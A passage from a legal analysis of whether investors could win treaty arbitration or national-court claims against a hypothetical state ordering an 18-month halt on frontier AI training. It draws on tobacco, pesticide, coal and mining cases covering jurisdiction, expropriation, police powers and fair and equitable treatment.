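The treaty's territorial scope could still limit the size of a claim over halted training. A model trained at a centre in State H might earn money in a hundred countries. State H could cite *Bayview* and argue that the treaty protects the centre and the local company, but not the developer's researchers in California or its subscribers elsewhere.

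A developer that had only planned to build would usually have no claim. However, some treaties forbid discrimination against investors who are still trying to enter the country. Eftekhar notes that under such a treaty, a would-be investor might be able to sue if the state treated it worse than a domestic or third-country rival.

### Where AI investors have treaties

The table shows whether investors could use a treaty without going through a holding company in a third country. "Yes" means only that a treaty with investor arbitration exists, and the investor would still have to meet the other tests.

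| Investor | State ordering the halt | Treaty claim available? |
|---|---|---|
| US developer | United States | No |
| US developer | Poland, Romania, Singapore, South Korea | Yes |
| US developer | Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | No |
| US developer | Canada | No |
| US developer | Mexico | Yes, but usually on narrow grounds |
| US developer | China | No |
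| Singaporean or South Korean shareholder | United States | Yes |
| British, Emirati, German, Japanese or Saudi shareholder | United States | No |
| German, Japanese, Singaporean or South Korean investor | China | Yes |

The United States signed most of its roughly 40 bilateral investment treaties in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly with developing countries and former communist states. It has also agreed to investor arbitration in several free trade agreements. This coverage suits the AI industry poorly, since an American developer has better treaty protection in Romania than in Britain, Germany or the Gulf states that are spending heavily on data centres.

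US investors have lost some of their treaty protection. NAFTA let them sue Canada and Mexico. Under the agreement that replaced it in 2020, they can no longer sue Canada, and a transitional period for older investments ended in 2023. They can still sue Mexico, but most must first go to the local courts and cannot claim for indirect expropriation or a breach of fair and equitable treatment. Investors with certain government contracts in sectors such as power and telecommunications have wider rights, but an AI developer that only bought electricity for its data centre would probably not qualify.

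If the US government ordered a halt, some foreign shareholders of an American laboratory might have a treaty claim, even though the laboratory would not. The South Korean company SK Telecom and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC have both invested in Anthropic, and both countries have trade agreements with the United States that allow investor arbitration. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, which have invested in OpenAI, have no such agreement.

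Even SK Telecom would face the objection, which the US government regularly raises under its own treaties, that a shareholder can claim only for harm to its own rights, such as the right to vote or to receive a declared dividend. On that view, a minority shareholder could not recover the fall in the value of its shares when the harm was done to the laboratory. A fund like GIC might also have to show that it had invested commercially rather than as an arm of its government.

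China has more than 100 investment treaties in force but none with the United States, so an American fund with shares in a Chinese AI company would need another way to bring a claim. Foreigners often invest in Chinese technology companies by buying shares in a Cayman Islands company that controls the Chinese business through contracts rather than ownership. A tribunal might have to decide whether those shares amount to an investment in China and, if Chinese law limits foreign ownership in that industry, whether the arrangement was lawful.

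### Suing through a holding company

A company whose home state has no suitable treaty can own its project through a subsidiary in a country that has one. Tribunals generally accept this if the subsidiary is in place early enough, but Philip Morris waited too long.

In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 the Philip Morris group transferred its Australian business to a Hong Kong company, Philip Morris Asia. Four months later the Hong Kong company gave notice of a claim under a 1993 treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015 as an abuse of rights. It found that there was already a reasonable prospect of the dispute at the time of the transfer, and that the main purpose of the transfer, perhaps the only one, was to gain treaty protection. The tribunal never decided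 whether plain packaging breached the treaty. Australia had spent about A$24 million on its defence by then and recovered roughly half.

In a case about an AI halt, it would be hard to say when the dispute became foreseeable. Suppose State H signed a halt agreement and the international body began testing a suspicious model two years later. A developer that moved its centre to a Singapore company after the testing began would be in much the same position as Philip Morris. A developer that did so soon after the signing would have a better argument, because the capability trigger might never have been met. In *Pacific Rim v. El Salvador*, a 2012 decision about a gold mine, the tribunal used a test more favourable to investors, which counts against a company only if a specific dispute was very probable, not merely possible, when it restructured. That test would probably protect the developer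 that moved soon after the signing, but the "reasonable prospect" test leaves more doubt.

A restructuring can also fail because the new company has put nothing into the project. Clive Palmer, an Australian businessman, owned Mineralogy, a mining company in a long dispute with the state of Western Australia. In early 2019 he added a new Singapore company, Zeph, to the chain of ownership. In 2020 Western Australia passed a law that cancelled two arbitration awards in Mineralogy's favour. Zeph then claimed A$300 billion from Australia under a regional trade agreement.

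The tribunal decided in September 2025 that it had no jurisdiction. The agreement protected an investor that "has made" an investment, and the arbitrators concluded that making one requires a commitment of resources. Zeph had acquired Mineralogy in exchange for about six million new shares of its own. Before the swap, Zeph's only capital was a single share worth one Singapore dollar, so the new shares were worthless when it issued them. Zeph also argued that it had managed Mineralogy and left profits in the business. The tribunal found little evidence of separate management, and the profits belonged to Mineralogy because it had never declared them as dividends.

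The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the award in 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *Zeph v Australia* (2026). Australia's attorney-general, Rowland, reported in *International Tribunal rejects Clive Palmer's claim against Australia* that the tribunal had ordered Zeph to pay A$13.6 million in costs. The tribunal did not decide whether the restructuring was also an abuse of process. Two of its three members had sat in the Philip Morris case.

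The Zeph tribunal relied closely on the wording of one agreement, so its decision does not mean that every holding company needs a large bank balance. An older treaty that simply protects "every kind of asset" gives a state fewer grounds to object. Kluwer Arbitration Blog cites the earlier case of *Vannessa Ventures v. Venezuela*, in which a majority reluctantly accepted a purchase price of $50 as enough. Clyde & Co, another law firm with an interest in advising investors, concludes that companies should choose their structure before a dispute takes shape and keep evidence of what each company contributed.

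Some treaties have a denial-of-benefits clause, which lets a state refuse protection to a shell company, meaning one that has no substantial business in its supposed home state and is owned by people from elsewhere. In *Pacific Rim*, a Canadian mining group had moved a subsidiary from the Cayman Islands to Nevada, and the subsidiary sued El Salvador under a trade agreement that included the United States but not Canada. The tribunal found that the move was not an abuse of process, but held that El Salvador could use such a clause to deny the agreement's benefits because the subsidiary did no substantial business in the United States. The case continued under El Salvador's domestic investment law, and the subsidiary lost in 2016.

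Tribunals disagree about when a state must use the denial-of-benefits clause. El Salvador used it after the arbitration had begun, and the tribunal accepted it. In *Plama v. Bulgaria*, a 2005 decision under the Energy Charter Treaty, the tribunal held that a denial could only affect the future, so a state that waited for a claim would be too late. A government planning an AI halt could reduce this risk by notifying shell companies of the denial before it issued the order.

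These clauses would also make it difficult for an American laboratory to acquire a foreign parent in order to sue the United States. The trade agreement with South Korea, for instance, lets the US government deny benefits to a Korean company that Americans own or control if it has no substantial business in South Korea.

### The worked case in full

State H has no investment treaty with the United States, the developer's home state. Before buying any land, the developer sets up its Singapore holding company, which owns all the shares in a local company in State H. The local company holds the land, the building, the chips and the operating licence.

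State H and Singapore signed their investment treaty in the 1990s. It protects every kind of asset, guarantees fair and equitable treatment, requires compensation for expropriation and allows investors to take disputes to ICSID. It contains no exception for national security or public welfare, and no denial-of-benefits clause. After opening, the centre trains models for 14 months before State H orders the 18-month halt.

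The American parent has no claim in its own name. The Singapore company is covered by a treaty because it is incorporated in Singapore. If the treaty allows it, the local company might also be able to sue, as Vattenfall's German subsidiaries did. Any award would have to avoid paying twice for the same loss.

The shares in the local company are an investment under the treaty's definition. The project also meets the Salini criteria, with the possible exception of duration, since State H could argue that 14 months of operation is too short. That argument is weak, because construction added to the project's duration and a $10 billion centre is built to operate for much longer than 14 months. The centre is clearly in State H's territory. It is less certain whether the weights of the models trained there are too, but the Singapore company does not need them to establish jurisdiction.

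State H's best objection would be that the Singapore company contributed too little. If the parent lent the $10 billion directly to the local company, the Singapore company might have contributed as little as Zeph did. If the parent instead put capital into the Singapore company, which then paid for the shares in the local company, the Singapore company can show a contribution. State H might still object that the funds came from America, but tribunals have usually not cared where an investor got its money unless the treaty requires them to.

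There is no obvious abuse of rights, since the Singapore company existed before the project did. That could change if State H had already signed the halt agreement, or publicly announced that it would, when the developer chose Singapore. But using a holding company to protect a new investment against general political risk is different from moving an existing business once a particular measure is expected.

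A tribunal would therefore probably accept jurisdiction. A denial-of-benefits clause could change that, because State H could then challenge whether the Singapore company does real business in Singapore, and an office with two directors and no staff would be weak evidence that it does. Without the Singapore company, the developer would have no treaty claim. Whether Singapore had joined the halt agreement would not affect jurisdiction unless the agreement had altered the older treaty.

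### What firms without a treaty can seek in national courts

A developer not covered by a treaty can still sue in the host state's courts, as RWE did in Germany. Laws that protect property often apply regardless of the owner's nationality. In most of Europe, for example, any company can invoke the property article of the European Convention on Human Rights. A developer covered by a treaty may also prefer the courts, but some treaties make the investor choose permanently between the courts and arbitration.

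A recent claim over a technology order succeeded in Denmark. In 2023 the Danish Centre for Cybersecurity ordered TDC NET, the country's largest digital infrastructure operator, to remove all Huawei equipment from a central part of its fibre network. The order relied on a 2021 law that lets the authorities forbid supply agreements they consider a threat to national security. As a Danish company, TDC NET had to use the Danish courts, whereas Huawei has brought a treaty claim over a similar exclusion in Sweden.

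On 24 June 2026 the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen ruled that the order was lawful but still an expropriation, for which the Danish constitution requires full compensation. The court reasoned that TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, that the ban in practice forced it to replace the whole network, and that the measure was "specifically directed at TDC NET and went beyond ordinary regulation" (quoted in Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*).

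The state had argued that TDC NET was partly to blame because it extended its contract with Huawei in 2020, when, the state said, it was already clear that Huawei had spied on the company. The court did not accept this as a reason to refuse compensation. But it awarded only 80 million of the 195 million kroner the company sought, because it considered the company's calculation of its loss too uncertain, according to B.T.'s *Staten skal betale 80 millioner til TDC for at fjerne Huawei-udstyr* (2026).

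The state appealed the ruling to the Danish Supreme Court in July over whether there was an expropriation (B.T., *Staten fortsætter opgør mod TDC i Højesteret*, 2026). TDC NET was considering its own appeal over the amount of compensation (Jacobsen, *Huawei-sag fortsætter*, 2026). If the Supreme Court upholds the reasoning, the ruling would help a developer that received an individual halt order more than one covered by a general law.

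Dutch courts reached the opposite result over coal. In December 2019 the Netherlands banned the use of coal to generate electricity, without general compensation, but allowed the newest plants to keep burning it until 2030. RWE and Uniper, another German energy company, had opened new plants only a few years earlier and claimed €1.4 billion and €1 billion respectively, according to Dutch News' *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022). Both also started ICSID cases. According to a minister's letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, these had ended by October 2023, which left the companies with only the Dutch courts.

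They lost in the district court in 2022. In June 2025 the court of appeal in The Hague also ruled that the state owed Uniper nothing (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). Uniper said its plant, which cost about €1.6 billion, would be worthless without coal. The court replied that there is no expropriation while a company keeps some economic interest in its assets or some meaningful use for them. Uniper had a lease of about 79 years on a well-placed harbour site, and it had praised the site's potential after coal in its own sustainability report. If an AI developer told its shareholders that a training centre could easily switch to running existing models, the government might quote that statement in court.

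The court then assumed that the ban was a very serious interference with Uniper's property and considered whether the burden was still fair. It gave great weight to what Uniper could have foreseen when it made its final investment decision in April 2009. Ministers had welcomed new coal plants, and the environmental permit for Uniper's plant had no end date. But ministers had also said repeatedly that such plants would have to fit within future climate policy and cut their emissions drastically during their lifetime. Although nobody had mentioned a ban, the court held that Uniper, as a large professional investor, should have expected such a measure if it failed to capture its emissions.

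RWE had an even weaker case over its older Amer plant. The plant was running entirely on biomass when the ban began to apply to it in January 2025, so the law only prevented it from going back to coal. The Gerechtshof Den Haag (2025) treated this as a limit on how RWE could use its property. RWE accepted the rulings, while Uniper appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which was not expected to decide before the end of 2026, according to Van Doorne's *Climate Change Litigation in Nederland* (2025).

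A frontier developer would have trouble claiming that a halt came as a complete surprise, particularly if its own executives had warned that AI could become dangerous. Under the Dutch reasoning, such warnings would count against it, and a signed halt agreement would count even more. But the Dutch government gave the newest plants ten years to prepare. In the worked case, State H gives no time to prepare, and the developer could argue that the halt did not have to be immediate just because it was foreseeable.

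An American laboratory facing a halt at home would have to rely on the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The nearest precedent for a temporary halt is *Tahoe-Sierra*, a 2002 Supreme Court case. A planning agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that losing all use of their land for that period automatically entitled them to compensation.

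The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. The government must normally pay compensation when it permanently bans all use of land, but land under a temporary ban recovers its value when the ban ends. The court said judges should consider the property's whole life and weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. But it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

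An 18-month halt on AI training would last longer than that year but only a little more than half as long as the 32-month Tahoe moratorium. The laboratory's best answer would be that idle chips, unlike land, cannot recover their value after a halt. This difference helps the laboratory show economic harm but also weakens its claim, because the Supreme Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of movable business property should expect that new regulation might even make it worthless.

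## When a halt counts as expropriation

If the Singapore company in the worked case gets past the objections to jurisdiction, it can argue that State H has expropriated the training centre. Investment treaties allow a government to expropriate, but normally only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process and in return for compensation. A government with a good reason to expropriate therefore still has to pay, so State H would do better to argue that the halt was not an expropriation.

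Since State H leaves the developer its title, the claim would be for indirect expropriation. A tribunal would ask how much of the investment's value the order destroyed, and for how long. If the loss is severe and lasting, most tribunals now also consider the police powers rule. Under this rule, regulation for public welfare is not expropriation, and the state owes no compensation, if the regulation is proportionate, non-discriminatory and made in good faith.

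### How much value the investor must lose

Tribunals usually require a "substantial deprivation" of the investment's value, use or enjoyment. *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl v. Oriental Republic of Uruguay* (ICSID, 2016) held that there is no indirect expropriation as long as "sufficient value remains". A fall in profits is not enough. Tribunals also look at control. In *Pope & Talbot v. Canada*, a dispute over timber exports, the tribunal asked whether the government had taken over daily management, detained staff or blocked dividends. A halt order does none of these, so an AI developer would have to base its claim on lost value.

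No fixed percentage of loss makes a halt an expropriation. The tribunal in *Chemtura Corporation v. Government of Canada*, a case about a banned pesticide, declined to set one because the answer can depend on what the tribunal treats as the whole investment. For example, a company that loses one of its ten buildings has lost a tenth of its investment if the ten are counted together, but all of it if that building is counted as a separate investment.

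Philip Morris argued that each type of cigarette Uruguay had banned was a separate investment. Uruguay replied with the example of an investor who owns 13 buildings. It argued that taking one building would be an expropriation, but that if a general safety rule stopped the owner from using seven because they contained asbestos, the tribunal should consider the effect on all 13. The tribunal said the right approach depends on the facts. It assessed the business as a whole, partly because the company had responded to the ban by changing prices across its entire range.

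In the worked case, the local company owns only the training centre, so the halt affects the whole investment. A cloud provider with 30 ordinary data centres and one training centre in State H, all in the same company, would have a much weaker claim over the same order because the halt would affect only part of its investment.

### How long the loss must last

A temporary measure is less likely to be an expropriation. *How Long Is Too Long?*, an article on sanctions, explains that tribunals use duration as a proxy for whether the investor can recover the use and value of its investment afterwards. In *LG&E v. Argentina*, the tribunal found that emergency measures affecting a gas business were not expropriation, partly because they were temporary.

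The halt in *S.D. Myers v. Canada* is closer in length to the one in the worked case. Canada closed its border to exports of a toxic waste for about 16 months, which stopped an American company from treating the waste in Ohio. The tribunal held that Canada had delayed the company's business opportunity but had not expropriated it. The company won on other grounds. In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt*, the tribunal found expropriation after the investor lost two hotels for about a year. A state-owned company had physically seized the hotels and evicted the investor.

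The *LG&E* tribunal left open an exception under which a temporary measure might still be an expropriation if the investment depends on doing certain things at particular moments and cannot survive a delay. An AI developer would rely heavily on this exception, because a model that leads the field today may be ordinary in 18 months.

An investor has a simpler case against a permanent ban. In *Rockhopper v. Italy*, a tribunal found expropriation after a coastal drilling ban ended an oil project, but a committee later annulled the award.

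### Whether the government's reasons matter

Some tribunals have looked only at the effect of a measure. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), an American company had built a hazardous-waste landfill. The municipality refused it a permit, and the state governor later turned the area into a nature reserve. The tribunal defined expropriation to include incidental interference that deprives an owner of a significant part of the expected economic benefit of its property. It saw no need to consider the governor's motives. A Canadian judge who reviewed the award called this definition "extremely broad".

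A reasonable argument for ignoring purpose is that treaties already list a public purpose, alongside compensation, among the conditions for a lawful expropriation. Philip Morris argued that the same purpose could not also excuse the government from paying. If it could, a government might avoid compensation by giving a good reason for whatever it did.

The Uruguay tribunal disagreed, saying that arbitrators must read a treaty in light of other international law that binds both countries, including the police powers rule. That rule is older than investment treaties. In 1903 a claims commission wrote that a government is not liable for the reasonable use of police powers during an epidemic. According to the tribunal, though, investment arbitrators began to follow the rule consistently only after 2000.

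When tribunals accept that a state can regulate without compensating investors for their losses, they still examine the measure. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), the authorities had refused to renew a landfill's permit, mainly because of local opposition. The tribunal accepted the principle but asked whether the investor's loss was proportionate to the public interest. It found no serious danger to health or the environment and ruled that Mexico had expropriated the site.

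Newer treaties often put the rule in an annex. The US model treaties of 2004 and 2012 provide that non-discriminatory regulation to protect public welfare is not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". The trade agreement between the European Union and Canada defines the exception more fully, limiting it to cases where a measure's impact is so severe in light of its purpose that it "appears manifestly excessive". Under this wording, the developer would have to show that 18 months of lost training was manifestly excessive compared with the danger State H was trying to prevent.

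State H's treaty dates from the 1990s and has no such annex. But the Uruguay tribunal also applied an old treaty without one, and it said the newer clauses "reflect the position under general international law". State H could therefore still invoke the rule. Another tribunal would not have to agree, since arbitral awards are not binding precedents.

### Philip Morris v. Uruguay

Philip Morris sold cigarettes in Uruguay through a local subsidiary, Abal. In February 2010, Abal and two Swiss companies in the group brought an ICSID claim under a 1988 treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay over two tobacco rules.

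The first rule, from August 2008, allowed only one version of each cigarette brand. Abal had been selling 13 versions under six brand names and had to drop seven, including Marlboro Gold, which made up more than 10 per cent of its sales. Uruguay had already banned words such as "light" and "mild". It argued that tobacco companies had replaced them with colours, and that smokers still believed some versions were safer than others. The second rule, from June 2009, enlarged health warnings from 50 to 80 per cent of the front and back of each packet.

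The companies asked the tribunal to order Uruguay to withdraw the rules, or to pay at least $22.3 million plus interest. On 8 July 2016 the tribunal rejected every claim.

All three arbitrators agreed that there was no expropriation. The larger warnings fell far short of one, because the Marlboro name and design were still recognisable on the packet. Abal lost some sales because of the single-presentation rule, but the subsidiary was still profitable. Except in 2010, its gross profit in each year from 2009 to 2013 was higher than it had been before 2008. The companies' own accounting expert said only that Abal would have earned more without the rules.

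The tribunal acknowledged in its ICSID award that it could have stopped there, but it went on to find that the police powers rule also defeated the claim. Uruguay had acted in good faith to protect public health, had treated foreign and domestic companies alike, and had adopted proportionate measures. The rules only had to be capable of helping to protect public health. Uruguay did not have to prove how much each one had reduced smoking, which would have been difficult because it had introduced several tobacco measures around the same time.

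Much of Uruguay's evidence came from the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty it ratified in 2004. The convention requires health warnings to cover at least 30 per cent of a pack's main display areas and says they should cover half or more. Its guidelines recommend covering as much of those areas as possible. The tribunal held that Uruguay could rely on the research behind the convention and did not have to do its own, especially given its limited resources. The WHO and the Pan American Health Organization also sent the tribunal submissions supporting Uruguay's rules.

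The convention supported the single-presentation rule less directly. It obliges countries to prevent the false impression that one tobacco product is less harmful than another, but it does not mention limiting each brand to one version. No other country had imposed such a limit. Uruguay had not studied the likely effects in detail and had kept few records of its discussions. The tribunal called the rule a "bright idea" but accepted it as a reasonable attempt to deal with a real problem.

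Because Switzerland had not joined the convention, the tribunal accepted that Uruguay might be unable to use it to excuse a breach of the investment treaty. But the tribunal could still treat the convention as evidence that Uruguay's rules were reasonable. State H could make the same argument about a halt agreement that Singapore had not joined.

The companies also claimed that the rules were arbitrary and breached fair and equitable treatment. The tribunal gave Uruguay a margin of appreciation, a concept from European human rights law that leaves national authorities some freedom to make policy choices. It said arbitrators should show "great deference" to governments on public health. Uruguay had to set some limit for its warnings, and could have chosen 60, 75 or 90 per cent. The companies had no legitimate expectation that the rules would stay the same, because Uruguay had made them no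 promises and a cigarette maker should expect regulation to become stricter. The tribunal added that a government may be the first to try a new kind of rule, as long as the rule has a rational basis and does not discriminate.

The companies' last major complaint was that Uruguay's courts had denied them justice. The Supreme Court and the highest administrative court had given apparently contradictory readings of the law behind the 80 per cent rule, and Abal had no further court to turn to. Abal also complained that the administrative court had relied partly on another tobacco company's case in upholding the single-presentation rule. The majority did not consider either problem serious enough to amount to a denial of justice.

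Gary Born, the arbitrator appointed by Philip Morris, dissented because he thought that Uruguay had denied Abal justice by leaving it without a remedy for the contradictory judgments, and that the single-presentation rule was arbitrary and disproportionate. According to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018), Born accepted that states deserve substantial deference but said that a measure must still meet a minimum standard of rationality and proportionality. The rule was an imperfect fit for its purpose, because it banned versions whose colours might not have misled anyone and a competitor got around it by launching new brands.

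Philip Morris had to pay all the costs of the arbitration and $7 million towards Uruguay's legal expenses. The $7 million alone was nearly a third of what the company had claimed. Some later treaties excluded tobacco measures from investor claims.

### Two product bans that survived

Uruguay restricted how companies sold cigarettes but did not ban sales. Two earlier cases under NAFTA concerned outright bans, which are more like a halt order.

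The first began with MTBE, an additive that helps petrol burn more cleanly. It was leaking from underground tanks in California and could make water taste of turpentine at five parts per billion. A University of California study commissioned by the state legislature recommended phasing out MTBE over several years. After public hearings, the governor, Gray Davis, ordered a ban in March 1999. Methanex, a Canadian producer of methanol, an ingredient of MTBE, claimed about $970 million, according to *Nafta Chapter Eleven Arbitral Tribunal* (2017).

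Methanex hired experts who argued that the university's study was flawed, that the ban cost more than it was worth, and that nobody knew enough about the risks of ethanol, the likely replacement. Methanex also alleged that Davis wanted to help ADM, a large ethanol producer that had donated to his campaign. To find evidence, a private investigator working for Methanex searched an ethanol company's rubbish on more than 100 mornings, but Methanex could still only ask the tribunal to infer a corrupt motive.

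*Methanex v. US, Final Award* (Rowley, Veeder and Reisman, 2005) rejected the expropriation claim. The tribunal pointed to a documented sequence of legislation, scientific study, public hearing and executive order, and found that California's ban was a lawful regulation. It held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it would refrain from such regulation. California had made no such promise, and Methanex knew that American regulators often restricted chemicals. The tribunal also found that it had no jurisdiction, because the ban was not closely enough connected to a methanol producer. It ordered Methanex to pay the United States about $4 million in costs.

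In *The Final Decision in Methanex v. United States*, Mann took the ruling to mean that non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest will almost never be expropriation. Mann was not a neutral observer, having led the work on a brief to the tribunal for IISD, a research organisation. The exception for specific promises could also matter in AI cases, since governments that want data centres may offer developers assurances. If State H had promised in writing not to restrict training for ten years, *Methanex* would help the developer.

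The other ban was on lindane, a pesticide that Canadian farmers used to protect canola seed. Canada's pesticide regulator began a special review in 1999, concluded that the chemical put workers at risk, and cancelled the registrations of Chemtura, an American company, in early 2002. Chemtura claimed $100 million, according to UNCTAD's *Chemtura v. Canada*.

An independent board of review later concluded that Canada's regulator had used too large a safety factor without adequate justification and had given companies too little time to comment. The regulator then did a new assessment and again reached a negative conclusion. Canada's expert told the tribunal that scientists could reasonably disagree about the safety factor. Even with a less cautious one, about half of the working conditions studied would still have failed.

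In *Chemtura Corporation v. Government of Canada*, the arbitrators considered whether the regulator had acted in good faith and within its mandate, whether Chemtura had had a fair chance to submit evidence, and whether later stages of the process had made up for earlier faults. They said it was not their job to decide whether lindane was dangerous. They also gave weight to restrictions in many other countries and to an international protocol that required governments to reassess lindane.

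Chemtura lost its expropriation claim because lindane accounted for only about a tenth of its Canadian subsidiary's sales and the subsidiary stayed in business. The tribunal added that the ban would in any case have been a valid use of police powers.

State H would therefore need a record showing who assessed the evidence, when the developer could respond, and how an independent body could review the decision, but it would not need to prove that its danger assessment was correct. If the danger seemed too urgent for a full process before the halt, a prompt review afterward might partly make up for its absence, as the board of review did in Canada.

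### Whether the 18-month halt goes far enough

The developer's loss would depend on what the order allowed it to keep doing. A halt limited to frontier training would let the centre run existing models for paying customers, or rent out its chips for other work. The centre might earn less, especially if the developer had paid for expensive networking equipment that only training requires, but it would still be a working business. Abal's continued profits defeated the claim against Uruguay, and income from existing models could defeat a developer's claim too.

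The developer might earn billions from models running in California, but that money would go to the American parent. State H could not easily count that income as remaining value while also relying on *Bayview* to exclude the parent's foreign business from the damages.

An order to close the whole building would be more serious. Suppose, for illustration, that the centre's value lies mostly in its chips, which have a useful life of five years. After 14 months they have 46 months left, and the 18-month halt would use up 39 per cent of that. If the centre could still earn half its normal income during the halt by running existing models, the loss would be about 20 per cent. The true figures could be higher, because chips earn the most while they are new. Still, neither figure looks like the near-total loss that tribunals usually require.

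The developer's best response would be that its business depends on timing. If its competitors kept training elsewhere, it could return after 18 months with an outdated model and chips, and never catch up. That would fit the exception in *LG&E*. But the argument would be weaker if the halt agreement stopped all the leading developers at once, since nobody could move ahead by training a larger model. The number of countries that joined the agreement could therefore affect the claim.

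A temporary order can also cause permanent damage. If the local company had borrowed heavily to build the centre, it might default and lose the centre to its lenders before the halt ended. In the worked case, however, the expropriation claim would probably fail because the developer would keep a valuable centre that it could use again.

### What an international finding could prove

State H would also want to rely on the police powers rule in case the tribunal found a substantial deprivation. The tobacco, MTBE and lindane cases leave it uncertain whether the rule would help, because none of the tribunals had to decide whether it protects a government that has destroyed an entire investment. In the tobacco and lindane cases the investor had not lost enough for an expropriation anyway, and in *Methanex*, the MTBE case, the tribunal had no jurisdiction.

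*Saluka v. Czech Republic*, decided in 2006, is a stronger precedent on that point. The Czech central bank had put a failing bank into forced administration, which wiped out a Dutch company's shareholding. The tribunal held that this was legitimate regulation, not expropriation. But the Czech Republic lost on fair and equitable treatment, as Colombia later did in *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, a dispute over a gold mine.

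In the worked case, an official finding that a model had reached the capability trigger could help State H much as the tobacco convention helped Uruguay. It would make a charge of protectionism less plausible and spare State H from having to do all the research itself. The halt agreement could be better evidence than the convention in one respect, because it would expressly require a halt, whereas the convention never mentioned Uruguay's single-presentation rule. If the agreement did not specify how long the halt should last, State H could argue that the government was entitled to choose 18 months, as Uruguay was to choose 80 per cent warnings.

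A test might show that a model can carry out AI research without human help, but it would not show how likely that ability is to cause a disaster, or how much an 18-month halt would reduce the risk. Evidence on both points would have to come from the agreement's scientific reports. If the test involved a model trained in another country, State H would also have to explain why it needed to stop training at this centre.

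The comparison with tobacco is weakest on evidence of harm. Researchers had measured the harm from smoking for decades, and the tribunal relied on a strong scientific consensus that tobacco kills. Much of the harm people fear from AI is predicted rather than observed. IISD questions whether tribunals would give governments as much freedom where the science is less clear and no comparable international framework exists. A halt agreement would supply a framework, but it could not by itself create a scientific consensus.

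The other two bans show that a government does not always have to wait until people have been harmed. In *Methanex*, one of the US government's experts warned that MTBE could take decades to reach drinking-water wells, so the contamination found so far understated the eventual problem. Canada also acted on an estimate of the risk to workers. But both predictions started from things scientists could measure, such as leaks at more than 4,000 sites in California or workers' exposure to lindane. There is less evidence of this kind that a new AI system might escape human control.

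A tribunal could defer to State H, on the grounds that arbitrators are badly placed to judge such a risk, or it could examine more closely whether the halt was proportionate. State H could prepare for closer examination by publishing its reasoning, explaining why a smaller restriction would not be enough, and reviewing the halt every few months. If a review found the danger smaller than expected and State H kept the centre closed anyway, the original finding would be a much weaker defence.

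## When a halt breaches fair and equitable treatment

A government can defeat an expropriation claim and still lose on fair and equitable treatment (FET), because expropriation depends mainly on how much the investor lost and FET mainly on how the government behaved. A company that keeps most of its value can still complain that officials broke a promise or shut it down without a hearing, and the police powers rule is not a defence to that complaint. The developer in the worked case would still have its training centre after the 18-month halt, so FET would probably be its main claim.

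In two cases, states defeated the expropriation claim but were still found to have breached fair and equitable treatment (FET). The Czech Republic lost *Saluka* on FET because it had given state aid to the other three large banks, which had similar bad debts, and had no good reason to exclude the one with a Dutch shareholder. In *S.D. Myers*, the arbitrators found that Canada had closed its border mainly to protect Canadian waste companies from American competition, and a majority held that this breached FET.

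### The parts of the standard

Treaties rarely define fair and equitable treatment (FET), so tribunals have worked out its content case by case. They differ over how specific a state's assurance must be to create a legitimate expectation. The *Tecmed* tribunal went furthest, saying in 2003 that an investor expects a state to act "free from ambiguity and totally transparently", a standard few governments could meet. In *Mobil v. Canada* (2012), the arbitrators said that NAFTA's version of FET was never meant as "a guarantee against regulatory change".

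Arbitrary conduct is a separate ground. The arbitrators in *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, a dispute over a gold mine, used four signs of it proposed by the law professor Christoph Schreuer, according to ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction, Liability and Directions on Quantum* (2021):

- The measure harms the investor without serving any apparent legitimate purpose.
- Officials act on discretion, prejudice or personal preference instead of legal standards.
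- The reasons they give are not their real ones.
- They wilfully disregard due process.

A measure can be illegal under national law without being arbitrary in this sense. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned an American-owned factory for six months, and an Italian official later annulled the order. The International Court of Justice still held in 1989 that the requisition was not arbitrary. On that reasoning, the German courts' ruling against the nuclear shutdown order of March 2011 would not by itself have proved a breach of fair and equitable treatment.

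Due process means a company should know the case against it and have a chance to answer. In *Clayton v. Canada* (2015), an American family sought to open a quarry in Nova Scotia after officials there encouraged them. A review panel then advised against the project because it conflicted with "community core values", a test the family had no fair notice of. A majority of the tribunal found a breach. A developer could make a similar complaint if an AI testing body applied an unpublished definition of the capability trigger.

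Some tribunals also consider proportionality, meaning whether the burden on the investor is reasonable given the government's aim. The police powers rule involves much the same test, but under FET an investor can argue the point without first proving that it lost nearly everything.

### Free-standing clauses and the customary minimum

Some treaties, including the one between State H and Singapore, simply require fair and equitable treatment. Others require only the minimum standard of treatment under customary international law, which is the least that every state owes to foreigners. The classic statement of that minimum comes from the 1926 *Neer* case, about Mexico's failure to catch the killers of an American. The commission held that a state breaches the standard only through outrage, bad faith, wilful neglect of duty or an obvious failure to meet international standards.

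Most tribunals agree that the minimum standard has risen since 1926, but they disagree about how much. In *Eco Oro* the majority accepted that an investor does not have to prove bad faith, but said the investor must show "some aggravating factor", such as gross unfairness or manifest arbitrariness. Under a free-standing FET clause, an investor can argue for a lower threshold. Lightfoot and colleagues expect this difference in treaty wording to affect how far FET protects technology companies.

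However, outcomes do not depend on the wording alone. In the disputes over the four bans below, Colombia lost under the stricter kind of clause, while Slovenia won under the looser kind.

### Four bans on mining and drilling

| Case | What the state banned | FET clause | Amount claimed | FET ruling | Damages |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Eco Oro v. Colombia | Mining in high moorland | Canada–Colombia trade agreement, tied to the customary minimum | $696 million | Breach, by majority | 0 |
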